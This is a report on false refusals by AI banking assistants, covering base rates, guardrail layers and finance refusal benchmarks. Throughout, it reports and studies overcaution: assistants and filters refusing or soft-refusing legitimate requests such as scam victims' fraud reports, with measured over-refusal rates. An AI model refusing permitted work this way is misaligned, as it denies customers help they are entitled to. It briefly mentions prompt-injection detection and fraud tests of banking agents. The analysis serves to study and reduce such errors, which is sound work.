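# False refusals by AI assistants in consumer banking: costs, causes and thresholds

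## Banking assistants and the two errors a filter can make

A banking assistant is a program in a bank's app, website or phone line that answers customers in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks on their accounts. Banks add guardrails to these assistants, which are separate filters or models that check what the customer writes or what the assistant is about to reply, and can block it. Guardrails stop fraudsters, abuse and invented answers, but they also stop some customers who asked for nothing improper. A false refusal occurs when the assistant declines, blocks or evades a legitimate request that it could properly have helped with. Over-refusal is a pattern of false refusals in one system, usually given as a rate. That rate may be a share of all messages, all harmless messages or all refusals, so it means little unless the denominator is stated.

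### What the assistants do

Customers mostly use banking assistants for routine tasks, such as checking a balance, querying a fee, reporting a lost card, disputing a payment, asking what happens if they miss a loan instalment, or comparing savings accounts. Deloitte's *AI banking chatbots from frustration to delight* (2025) surveyed 2,027 customers of US banks, who used chatbots mainly for technical support (60%) and questions about existing accounts (53%), though 37% had never used one. Bank of America's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports that its assistant, Erica, had 20.6 million users in 2025, who interacted with it nearly 700 million times. In the UK, NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI* reports that its assistant, Cora, handled 12.9 million conversations with retail customers in the same year.

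Older bank chatbots follow a script. Marketplace's *For banking customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023) likens them to automated decision trees in its report on a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warning that poorly deployed chatbots can harm customers. Such a chatbot matches the customer's words to a branch and gives the reply that a person wrote for that branch in advance. Erica was still fairly close to this design in August 2025, when it drew on more than 700 responses, according to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025). A scripted system can misread a question, but it can only give replies that someone at the bank wrote.

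An assistant built on a large language model writes each reply from the customer's message, the bank's instructions and often a handful of retrieved documents. It can handle wording that nobody foresaw and ask follow-up questions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at NatWest, which questions customers about a suspicious payment and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. On about 3,000 simulated cases, its classification accuracy was up to 30.6% higher than that of the bank's older phone-menu system. But a model that can attempt an answer to anything will also attempt answers the bank does not want it to give, so the bank has to restrict it.

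The newest assistants can carry out requests as well as answer questions. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) describes a tool that takes a customer's request for a payment, breaks it into steps and executes it. *FraudBench* (2026), a test of banking agents' resistance to fraud, is based on the difference between an agent that answers a banking question and one that can reset a PIN, unfreeze a card or move money. A mistake by the second kind of agent can empty an account, which gives the bank a good reason to filter more strictly. But refusing a legitimate request also harms the customer more here, since someone who cannot get a card unfrozen has lost more than someone who cannot get a question answered.

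### Three reasons for a "no"

An assistant may refuse a request because it looks harmful, because the firm does not permit the assistant to handle it, or because the assistant lacks the evidence to answer. These can all be good reasons to refuse, but an assistant can apply any of them wrongly.

A banking assistant should refuse to explain how to open an account with a stolen identity, but it should answer a parent who asks how to open an account in a daughter's name, or a victim who asks how a thief managed to open one in theirs. The three messages share most of their vocabulary. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how models handle such look-alikes. Three small open models were trained on 20,000 ordinary exchanges plus 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but rejection rates for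 harmless look-alikes, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process, also passed 20%. The two rates rose together as training went on. None of the prompts came from banking, and commercial assistants run on far larger models, so the 20% figure should not be applied to a bank. The joint rise is the more useful finding, because it suggests that developers who train a model to refuse more harmful requests should expect it to refuse more harmless ones too.

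Refusals on grounds of permission depend on the firm's own rules. NatWest's fraud assistant has custom filters against unauthorised product requests, questions that probe internal processes, and messages in languages other than English. Many banks also have to observe the advice boundary, the legal line between general financial information and regulated personal advice. If a customer asks whether to move their pension into shares, an assistant with no authority to advise is right to decline. Ideally it then passes the customer, with the conversation so far, to a human or a specialist team, which is called a handoff. An assistant that declines to explain how a fixed-rate mortgage differs from a variable-rate one, because it mistakes the question for a request for advice, has made a false refusal.

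Sometimes the rule itself is too broad. Suppose a customer reports a stolen card in Polish to an assistant that accepts only English. The filter refuses the message, as the bank set it to do, but the request is legitimate and the bank could have passed it to someone who reads Polish. A refusal that follows the bank's rules can therefore still be wrong if the bank could properly have helped.

The third reason concerns evidence. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks about penalties for paying off a mortgage early. The assistant must find the current policy and answer from it. If the retrieved documents do not contain the policy, the assistant should abstain, saying "I don't know" because no answer is supported. If the documents do contain the policy and the model still says "I don't know", the abstention is false. An intermediate case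 arises when the bank has a clear policy but the search step fails to fetch it. The model's abstention is then reasonable given the documents it received, but the system as a whole has made a false refusal because the bank could have answered the question.

False abstentions are easy to produce. Katerenchuk and colleagues compared several ways of training their model on 258 banking questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable. The fine-tuned variant that had learned to abstain most reliably declined 13.2% of the questions, or about 34. Only 56% of those refusals were correct, so it should have answered about 15 of the questions it declined. The sample is small, but it comes from real institutions' material.

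Customers can't easily tell whether an assistant refused because it lacked knowledge or for safety or policy reasons, and there is some evidence that the two kinds of refusal overlap inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one prompt that a model should refuse because it lacks the knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety or policy reasons, and an answerable twin of each. They then compared the model's internal activity on each refusal prompt and its twin. In all six models they studied, the shift towards refusal pointed in a similar direction for both kinds, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. Signals specific to one reason became prominent mainly in the later layers. The study used small open models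 and general prompts, but it suggests that a bank that adjusts a model to reduce one kind of refusal may also change the other.

The reasons for refusal need separate labels in a bank's records because their remedies differ. A harm filter may need a new setting, a permission rule may need redrafting, and a run of false abstentions may mean that the search step is broken or the fees page is out of date.

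Refusals can also be hard or soft. A hard refusal is explicit, such as "I can't help with that". A soft refusal is an evasive or generic reply that leaves the request unmet, such as a paragraph on how fees vary by account type when the customer asked why they paid £12 on Tuesday. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusal wording, distinguishes replies that only offer an alternative from those that provide it. For example, "I can't help you get into that account, but here is how to secure your own" provides an alternative if the steps follow. Soft refusals are harder to count. Katerenchuk and colleagues acknowledge that their figures capture "I don't know" and close variants, and may miss replies that hedge.

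### Two errors and a threshold

A filter for harmful messages typically gives each message a risk score and blocks those that score above a set threshold. It can err by blocking a harmless message or by letting a harmful one through. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of harmful messages it lets through. Lowering a given filter's threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

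Suppose customers send an assistant 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and flags 2% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Filter blocks it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful message** | 950 (correct refusals) | 50 (misses) | 1,000 |
| **Harmless message** | 19,980 (false refusals) | 979,020 (correct passes) | 999,000 |
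| **Total** | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 50 of 1,000 harmful messages, a miss rate of 5%, and blocks 19,980 of 999,000 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 2%. Only 950 of the 20,930 messages it blocks are harmful, or about 4.5%, even though both error rates look low. It blocks about 21 harmless messages for each harmful one it stops.

Most of the filter's refusals are wrong because harmful messages are rare. In a million messages, it refuses 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones and 95% of the 1,000 harmful ones. Even if it caught every harmful message, under 5% of its refusals would be correct at the same false-positive rate. Cutting that rate to 0.1% while still catching 95% of harmful messages would reduce wrongful refusals to 999, and nearly half of all refusals would be correct. If 1% of messages were harmful instead of 0.1%, about a third of the original filter's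 refusals would be correct.

This makes laboratory results easy to misread. On a test set that is half attacks and half harmless messages, the filter in the table would be right in 98% of its refusals. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The filter classifies 98% of the million messages correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.9%. Atreya and colleagues report that NatWest's input guardrails detected hate speech and prompt injection (text that tries to override the assistant's instructions) with over 98% accuracy, on tests that included harmless examples. This suggests the guardrails recognise attacks well, but readers would also need separate error rates and the share of attacks in live traffic to work out how many ordinary customers are turned away.

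The same table works for the other reasons to refuse, with "off-limits" or "unanswerable" in place of "harmful". Readers of the technical literature should check which error each paper calls a "false positive". Katerenchuk and colleagues, for example, use "false positive" for an unsupported answer the model should have withheld, and "false negative" for an unnecessary refusal.

### Why false refusals go uncounted

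The 50 misses in the example are much more likely to come to a manager's attention than the 19,980 false refusals. If an assistant tells a customer that their mortgage has no early repayment charge and the bank then charges one, the customer has good reason to complain and a transcript that contradicts the bill. In a false refusal, the customer asks a question, the assistant politely apologises and the customer stops typing, which leaves a transcript with nothing untrue in it.

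Many operators track containment, the share of conversations that end without a human agent. This measure counts a customer who gives up after a refusal as a success. A handbook chapter published by Manning warns against this practice, and counts abandoned chats as failures and planned transfers to staff as successes. Even Ada, which sells customer-service chatbots, concedes that containment does not show whether the problem was resolved, and that a customer may well have left because the chatbot failed.

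Quality reviews can also miss false refusals. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a rubric for grading human agents' customer service that counts a customer's experience as positive or neutral if they show no sign of dissatisfaction at the end of the call. If the rubric were applied to a chatbot, a customer who gave up without complaining would receive the same mark as one who got what they came for.

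There is no good figure for how many customers of bank assistants leave like this, but Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, studied a similar problem: customers who write to a company, wait for a human agent and leave without closing the chat. As far as they know, every company assumes that it served these people, which inflates its quality measures. Across 17 companies, between 3% and 70% of conversations might have ended this way, with an average of 22%. That is an upper bound, because some of the silent customers had received their answer and did not say thank you. At one US telecommunications company, where the researchers analysed the conversations in detail, 12.6% were true silent abandonments, and 71.3% of all the customers who abandoned did so silently. Those customers left because of a queue, so the percentages do not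 measure how often customers leave after a refusal, but in both cases the company's records fail to show that the customer left without being served. The same gap exists in the records of automated phone menus, where an earlier estimate that Castellanos and colleagues cite put abandonment at 17%.

Banks and their customers can give very different accounts of how well chatbots work. Bank of America says in a press release that more than 98% of Erica's users find the information they need, but the release gives no method for the figure. WTOP's *Bank Chatbots are ‘Fast but Stupid’* (2025) cites an Accenture survey of 49,300 banking customers in which only 29% were satisfied with their bank's chatbot. The two figures cover different people and different questions, and Erica may well be better than most. Still, a bank that relied only on figures like Bank of America's would have little reason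 to look for false refusals.

Recording whether the assistant resolved each query reveals differences that a containment figure would blur. Katerenchuk and colleagues did this for 3,297 queries at a large US credit union. With their newer model, satisfaction was 66.7% for resolved queries and 25.9% for unresolved ones. Resolution figures still do not isolate false refusals, since a query can go unresolved for other reasons. Castellanos and colleagues found that timestamps could not distinguish customers who had left from those who had received an answer, so they had to analyse the text of the conversations. Similarly, a bank that wants to count its false refusals needs someone to read a sample of refused requests and judge whether the assistant could have helped with each.

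## Where in the system a harmless request gets refused

A message to a banking assistant passes through several checks before the customer gets a reply, and each check can stop it by mistake. Suppose a customer writes: "Someone phoned pretending to be your fraud team. They said criminals were laundering money through my account and got me to move £4,000 to a new one. Can you get it back?" The customer is reporting authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer persuades the victim to send the money. The request is plainly legitimate, and it is urgent because the money gets harder to recover as the scammer moves it on.

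NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for the company's guardrail toolkit, lists five places where a developer can put a check: the customer's message, the course of the conversation, the retrieved documents, the tools the assistant calls, and the reply. Checks on the message and the reply are the most common. The model itself also refuses some requests because its developer trained it to. At Ryt Bank in Malaysia, customers make payments by chatting with an assistant. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how each message there goes first through a guardrail, then to a classifier that works out what the customer wants, then to an agent that does the task, with a confirmation by the customer at the end. The paper also includes the prompts, which show where a fraud report might be mishandled.

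### The input filter

The input filter checks whether the customer's message, sometimes along with earlier turns, can go further. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* explains that this filter can reject a message and end all processing, so a scam report blocked here never reaches the later layers. The filter can also alter a message, for example by masking sensitive data. If it masked the scammer's account number, the assistant would lose a detail the bank needs to trace the payment.

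Ryt Bank's filter is a language model with a prompt that lists categories of unsafe input. One category covers theft, fraud and money laundering, and the prompt doesn't distinguish a customer reporting fraud from one planning it. The bank also trained the filter on labelled examples, which may well teach it the difference. Chua and colleagues argue that a model that takes the conversation into account raises fewer false alarms than keyword matching, but they also describe responding to new attacks on the assistant by adding a phrase to a blocklist within hours. If a bank also blocklisted scammers' phrases, it would block victims who quote them.

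### Why financial words mislead filters

Victims reporting a crime and offenders seeking help to commit one both use terms such as "fraud", "laundering", "stolen card" and "fake account". Their requests differ in who is speaking and what they want done, but a general filter often can use only the words themselves.

Linguists distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applied the distinction to filters for hate speech and misinformation, which can censor people who quote harmful language to oppose it. A scam victim who quotes the scammer is in much the same position. Newer filters still make this mistake. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail model, found that the model sometimes treated the mention of a sensitive subject as an endorsement of harm. It also found that many of the prompts labeled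 harmless were debatable, so some measured false positives are disagreements about labels.

*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on prompts drawn from the rules of particular industries. For finance, the researchers generated prompts that broke a rule, then rewrote them to keep the topic but reverse the intent. On the harmless prompts based on guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, Meta's Llama Guard 2 flagged 75%, its later Llama Guard 4 flagged 38%, and Amazon's Bedrock guardrail flagged 15%. Microsoft's Azure filter flagged none, but it also caught none of the harmful finance prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) caught 86% of the harmful finance prompts, and its overall score implies that it flagged only about 4% of the harmless ones, if the set holds equal numbers of each. The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so ordinary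 bank traffic should produce lower rates of false flags. Still, the spread suggests that a bank's choice of filter greatly affects how many harmless requests are flagged.

Detectors built for scams sometimes flag harmless conversations too. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a test on 76 harmless conversations that resembled scams, including genuine fraud alerts from banks and real customer-support contacts. The detector flagged five of them (6.6%), compared with 2.7% of ordinary conversations. Because the sample was small, the true rate for scam-like conversations could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

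General tests of over-refusal may understate the problem in banking. The guardrail in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) flagged only 4% of harmless prompts on XSTest, a set of questions with alarming words, such as how not to "bomb" a school test. A filter that works out what "bomb" means there will let the question through, but the same method won't clear a victim's fraud report, because "fraud" means the same thing to the victim as to the fraudster. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026), a proposal for testing AI in Nigerian financial firms, points out that three other common tests, ToxiGen, BBQ and TruthfulQA, contain no material on financial fraud. Good scores on those tests therefore don't show how a model will treat fraud reports.

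### The topic restriction

The next layer uses the message and the conversation so far to classify the request and determine whether the assistant handles that kind. Ryt Bank's classifier has six labels, none of which fits a fraud report: payments, transaction history, account details, spending insights, general questions and casual chat.

The customer's message mentions moving money, so the classifier might label it a payment, and the assistant would then ask for a recipient and an amount. If the classifier labels it a general question, the assistant might reply with advice on avoiding scams, which would be a soft refusal. If the classifier's confidence is low, the assistant can ask the customer what they mean, which is slower but safer. Ryt Bank may take fraud reports through another channel, but an assistant with no label for them could easily fail to send the customer there. NatWest's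 triage agent avoids this problem because the bank built it to take fraud reports.

A restriction on advice could also flag the message. The guardrail in *GLiGuard* has a category for unauthorised legal, medical or financial guidance. If the customer added "Do you have to refund me?", a filter with such a category might classify this question about the bank's own refund policy as a request for legal advice.

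### The model's own refusals

A message that gets this far goes to the main model along with the bank's instructions. The model may still refuse it because of its safety training, which a bank that bought the model did not design and cannot easily inspect.

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their rules for 45 categories of harm, then used one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, to sort all the answers into types, such as absolute refusal or refusal with stated exceptions. All four models gave the same type of rule in only five categories (11%). Llama-3.3-70B described an absolute refusal in 80% of categories and GPT-4.1 in 20%. The models often broke their stated rules, so a bank can't rely on a model's own account of what it will refuse. None of the four is current, but their disagreement suggests that switching models may change which customers a bank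 turns away, even if the bank's own rules stay the same.

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, tested 12 open models on 600 requests in which alarming wording and harmful results could each appear without the other. On harmless requests with alarming wording, refusal rates ran from 5% to 65%. The model that refused 5% complied with 78% of harmful requests in innocent wording, while the model that refused 65% complied with 18%. This is not a strict trade-off, because models with similar protection can differ a good deal in over-refusal. Another model complied with 20% of the disguised harmful requests but refused 38% of the harmless ones.

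The instructions given to a model also affect how often it refuses harmless requests. Without extra instructions, Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 66% of harmless requests containing sensitive words. This fell to 46% with a prompt that stressed safety and to 50% with one that told the model to think about consequences. If a bank adds a stern warning about fraud to its instructions, its assistant may therefore refuse some customers who are trying to report fraud.

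### Document retrieval

Before the model answers, a search step usually fetches passages from the bank's documents. This step can cause a false refusal by missing the page on scam refunds. It can also cause one when it works as intended, because a search about a scam tends to return pages that may describe how criminals operate or quote what they say.

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, a test of how harmful text in retrieved passages affects the answer to a harmless question. It pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, in 15 arrangements that range from all harmless to all harmful. The test covers six domains, and 90 of its 495 items are financial. A language model classified each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal.

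Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. In the more detailed analysis of a Llama model, harmless passages alone had little effect on the refusal rate, but one harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled it. Extending the same pattern from three passages to seven increased refusals by about 20% to 25%. Llama refused chemical questions most often, while Qwen's few refusals were mainly of financial questions.

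These rates would probably be lower in a bank. The harmful passages in RagRefuse include instructions for crimes such as insider trading, whereas a bank's page about scams is much milder. The test also required models to use only the passages supplied. When every passage was harmful, some of the harmless questions may not have been answerable from them, so a model that said it couldn't answer may have been right to abstain.

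The same paper offers a remedy called steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers averaged the activity at one layer of the model over harmless questions it answered, did the same for harmless questions it refused, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, *v*, is the direction from refusing towards answering. For each word or part of a word the model generated, they replaced the activity *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the size of the change. Steering cut Llama's refusals of harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3%, and Qwen's from 4.7% to zero.

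That is a large gain for a method that needs no retraining, but the evidence for it is one-sided. The researchers used part of the test set to choose the layer and strength that produced the most direct answers. They say steering preserves proper refusals, but their main results don't include how often the steered model refuses harmful questions. Steering could also make an assistant invent a refund policy when it should say "I don't know", so a bank would need to measure both harmful answers and invented ones before using the method.

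### Permission to act

When a customer asks the bank to do something, for example recall a payment or freeze an account, the system at this layer checks the proposed action, the customer's identity, the state of the account and the bank's rules. It can allow the action, refuse it or pass the case to a person.

The simulated bank in *FraudBench* gives its agent 17 tools and a policy for using them. The agent first checks identity by matching two of four personal details. A scam victim might fail this check because they are panicking, or because the scammer has already changed their phone number or email address.

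The agent may still refuse a customer who passes the identity check, because a scammer could be telling the customer what to ask for. It therefore also has to consider what happened earlier. For example, repeated failed attempts can lock a card until the customer goes to a branch, and something a caller admits early on can rule out an otherwise acceptable transfer. These rules are sensible, but a scam victim's account may show the same warning signs: failed logins, a payment to a new recipient, and an admission that they moved money on a stranger's instructions. A money mule, someone who passes on criminal money, could make the same admission.

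All four agents in the main FraudBench comparison did worst on money mules, handling at most two of nine scenarios safely. Developers have good reason to tighten the rules on these cases, but if the new rules are crude, the agents will refuse more victims. FraudBench can't yet measure how many, because its current release contains only attacks and no matching legitimate customers.

### The output filter

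The last layer checks the draft reply for private data, harmful content or unsupported claims. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes an older design for producing documents in payment disputes, with separate services for privacy and content. A draft that failed either check went to manual review or back to the model for another attempt, so a false alarm caused a delay even if staff later corrected it. Different teams also wrote slightly different rules for the same thing, such as what counts as a leak of personal data.

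A useful reply to the scam victim might confirm the amount, the time and the account that received the money. That account belongs to someone else, so a strict privacy filter could block the reply. If the reply also explains how the scam worked, a content filter could block it. In both cases the customer sees a refusal, even though the question and the model's answer were appropriate. Staff who review only the customer's message will not find the cause.

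### How the errors add up

Suppose each layer wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless messages and the layers err independently. With *n* layers, the share that at least one blocks is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Five layers that each block 1% of harmless messages therefore block 4.9% together (1 − 0.99⁵), and a sixth raises the total to 5.9%.

Operators accept the false refusals that extra layers add because the layers also catch more attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with assumed rates. If the model refuses 60% of a certain attack, the input filter catches 70% and the output filter catches 50%, only 6% gets past all three, compared with 40% for the model alone. In this example, the two filters wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

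Real layers are unlikely to be independent, because many of them react to the same words. Overlap lowers the total refusal rate, to 1% if all five layers flagged the same messages. But it also concentrates refusals on particular customers, so the average across all traffic could look acceptable even if fraud victims were refused much more often.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old, small open model, using 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. With one safeguard at a time, the system refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts. It refused 60% with at least one of the seven, well below the 81% that independent errors would produce. With all seven running together, it refused 83%, including 23 prompts it had not refused with any single safeguard, because some safeguards change the prompt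 or instructions that later ones receive.

A modern bank assistant should do much better than 83%, but the experiment still gives banks a reason to test the whole system as well as its parts. It also shows that a low block rate on ordinary instructions doesn't guarantee a low refusal rate on harmless look-alikes. The researchers set one safeguard to block 1% of ordinary instructions, and with it in place the system refused 26% of the look-alikes, with the model alone accounting for eight percentage points.

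A system can limit the damage by not letting a single flag block a message. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer design for government chatbots in which three layers only add to a running risk score. The rates below are estimates Patil drew from published literature, and nobody has measured them in a deployed system.

| Layer | Estimated false-positive rate | Effect of a flag | Rate after that effect |
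|---|---|---|---|
| Access credentials and signed instructions | about 0% | Blocks | about 0% |
| Known attack patterns | 0.5% | Blocks | 0.5% |
| Intent and topic | 3.5% | Adds to risk score | 1.05% |
| Risk across the conversation | 1.0% | Adds to risk score | 0.30% |
| Unusual behaviour | 2.5% | Adds to risk score | 0.75% |
| Agreement between several models | 0.5% | Escalates | 0.04% |
| Human review | about 0% | Resolves the case | about 0% |
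| **Combined** | **7.8%** | | **about 2.6%** |

The lower total depends mainly on the assumption that only 30% of flags from the three scoring layers lead to a block. If half did, the combined rate would be about 4%. The last automated layer also contributes little because it runs on only 5% to 10% of messages.

Patil separately simulated four of the layers on 1,436 scenarios. The false-positive rate was 13.8% when any flag counted and 2.9% when a block needed further evidence. Patil's comparison with other systems pairs the 2.9% with a detection rate of 72.9%, but that detection rate comes from the version in which any flag counts. The two figures shouldn't be paired, because the stricter rule may well miss more single-message attacks.

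The rule may also help fraud victims less than other customers. In the simulation, a second flag from the intent layer on a later turn counts as further evidence. A customer who mentions laundering in one message and describes the fake fraud team in the next could trigger both flags just by answering the assistant's questions.

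## How often financial assistants refuse wrongly

Measured rates of wrongful refusal in finance run from zero to 78%, mainly because the tests differ in what they ask and what they count. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest rates, from a test that put ordinary questions about company accounts to language models. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) counted how often AI agents serving the customers of a simulated bank failed to do something they should have done. Katerenchuk and colleagues tested whether a model abstains only when a bank's documents contain no answer. The highest rates come from Kang and colleagues, who tested guardrails on harmless requests about sensitive financial subjects.

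| Study | System | Requests | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | 13 language models and filters | 2,000 questions on company reports | 0% to 0.83% of questions |
| Huyut | Four models acting as bank agents | 156 cases at a simulated bank | About 1.6% of episodes in the basic set-up |
| Katerenchuk and colleagues | A model that answers from bank documents | 258 questions, some unanswerable | About 6% of questions for one version |
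| Kang and colleagues | 19 guardrails | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 0% to 78% of harmless requests |

None of these rates comes from a bank's live traffic.

### Ordinary questions

TRIDENT mainly tests whether models refuse requests that breach professional codes. Its finance part has 911 prompts, each of which violates the ethics code of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so Hui and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 harmless questions from FinQA, a test of arithmetic on companies' financial reports, and counted the refusals.

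GPT-4o rejected 0.3% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.2%, while Qwen3-235B rejected none. Three models specialised in finance rejected between 0.5% and 0.8%. Llama Guard 3, one of Meta's safety filters, had the highest rate, at 0.83%.

These results suggest that models don't refuse questions just because they concern money. But a question about a company's revenue growth gives a model very little reason to refuse, because it mentions no crime, asks for no advice and doesn't involve anyone's account. Hui and colleagues also ran their main evaluation without a system prompt, the standing instructions in which a bank would set out its rules. If they ran the FinQA check the same way, the models had no bank rules to misapply.

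Some financial safety tests don't check whether models refuse harmless requests. *FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,881 harmful requests in English and Chinese, drawn from court cases, ethics exam questions and earlier test sets. On one model, a safety instruction written for finance cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 81.7% to 47.7%. The main experiments include no harmless requests, so they don't show whether the model became better at recognising harm or simply refused more of everything. The second explanation is plausible because a prompt that stressed safety made a model refuse more harmless requests in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

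### Sensitive but harmless requests

Kang and colleagues built five finance test sets, each from one organisation's policy document. The FINRA set draws on the regulator's 2025 oversight report, and the US Treasury set on a 2024 review of AI in financial services. A language model extracted rules about what an assistant must not help with, such as insider trading or falsifying audit records. It then wrote five harmful and five harmless requests for each rule. (The reversal of harmful prompts described earlier is the benchmark's general method, not the one it uses for finance.)

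The researchers asked for harmless requests that were as long, detailed and realistic as possible, and had the harmful ones reworded to sound socially useful. This makes the harmful requests hard to spot. The harmless ones may not look much like customers' messages, since real questions to banking assistants average about ten words in Katerenchuk and colleagues' data.

The table gives results for eight of the 19 guardrails. "Caught" is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail flagged, and "false flags" is the share of harmless requests that it flagged.

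| Guardrail | FINRA: caught | FINRA: false flags | Treasury: caught | Treasury: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 83.5% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 68.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 47.7% | 47.8% | 47.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.3% | 46.3% | 58.6% | 46.7% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 44.7% | 10.9% | 59.3% | 12.1% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 79.3% | 6.3% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| WildGuard | 62.7% | 0.7% | 79.1% | 0.2% |
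| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 65.8% | 0% | 79.1% | 0.2% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates given earlier for Llama Guard 2 (75%), Llama Guard 4 (38%) and Bedrock (15%) are from a third set, based on OECD guidance, not the FINRA set.

A filter's false-flag rate means little without its catch rate. Azure's filter, OpenAI's text moderation service and the smaller of Google's two ShieldGemma filters flagged nothing, harmless or harmful. Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless FINRA requests as often as harmful ones, so it did no better than chance. Llama Guard 2 caught more of the harmful requests in the FINRA set than any other filter, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones, so its flags are weak evidence that a request is harmful.

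Granite Guardian caught nearly as many harmful FINRA requests as Llama Guard 2 but wrongly flagged about a twelfth as many harmless ones. WildGuard and LLM Guard caught fewer harmful requests but flagged almost no harmless ones.

The rates also depend on how much of the exchange the filter is given. Kang and colleagues reran the filters on the requests that a language model had answered, this time with the answers attached. On the FINRA set, NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive flagged 0.3% of the harmless requests on their own but 51% with the answers. Bedrock's rate fell from 11.5% to 2.7%, and it still caught about 35% of the harmful requests. Granite Guardian flagged almost nothing with the answers attached, and the share of harmful requests it caught fell from 75% to 7%. A bank that tests a filter on customers' messages alone and then runs it on whole exchanges could badly misjudge how often it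 flags harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones.

### Questions the documents may not answer

Katerenchuk and colleagues, most of whom work for Backbase, built FinRAG-12B, which the company supplies to more than 40 financial institutions. The 258 test questions came from three institutions and covered retail and commercial banking. Each question came with five passages, and people had labelled whether the passages contained enough information to answer it.

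The untuned base model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, refused 4.3% of the questions, FinRAG-12B 12.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 20.2%. The team describe these results as under-refusal, balanced refusal and over-refusal. The refusal rates alone don't support those labels, because the team report neither how many questions deserved a refusal nor what share of each model's refusals were right.

Their comparison of training methods fills part of the gap. For each of four versions of the model, the team report how many questions it refused and what percentage of those refusals were correct. The counts below are calculated from those percentages. "External" data is mostly public material that teaches the model to answer from sources, and "internal" data comes from banking conversations and includes examples of when to abstain.

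| Training data | Refused | Rightly | Wrongly | Unanswerable questions it still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External only | 1 | 0 | 1 (0.4% of all questions) | At least 47 |
| Internal only | 45 | 24 | 21 (8%) | At least 23 |
| Both, mixed together | 120 | 47 | 73 (28%) | Unknown |
| Both, external first | 34 | 19 | 15 (6%) | At least 28 |

The version trained on mixed data correctly refused about 47 of the 258 questions, so at least that many, or 18%, were unanswerable. An ideal assistant would have refused at least 18%, which is close to GPT-4.1's 20.2%. GPT-4.1 may have refused the wrong questions, but its total is not evidence of over-refusal. FinRAG-12B refused only 31 questions, so even if all of those refusals were right, it answered at least 16 questions that the documents could not support.

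The last version in the table gives the best indication of FinRAG-12B's own rate of false refusals, because it used the same two-stage training and refused a similar share of questions. It wrongly refused about 6% of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate for similar questions could be from about 4% to 9%.

When the team mixed all the training data together, the model wrongly refused 28% of the questions. Training on external data first reduced this to 6%. The version that almost never refused had the highest score on QA F1, one of the paper's main measures, because QA F1 covers only answerable questions. A bank that chose a supplier by such a score could end up with the assistant most likely to invent an answer.

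The team also varied the share of abstention examples in the training data from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points, and found that 22% worked best. Below that, the model gave more unsupported answers, and above 26% it declined many questions it could have answered. The team do not publish the error rates for each step, so readers can't see how sharply they change.

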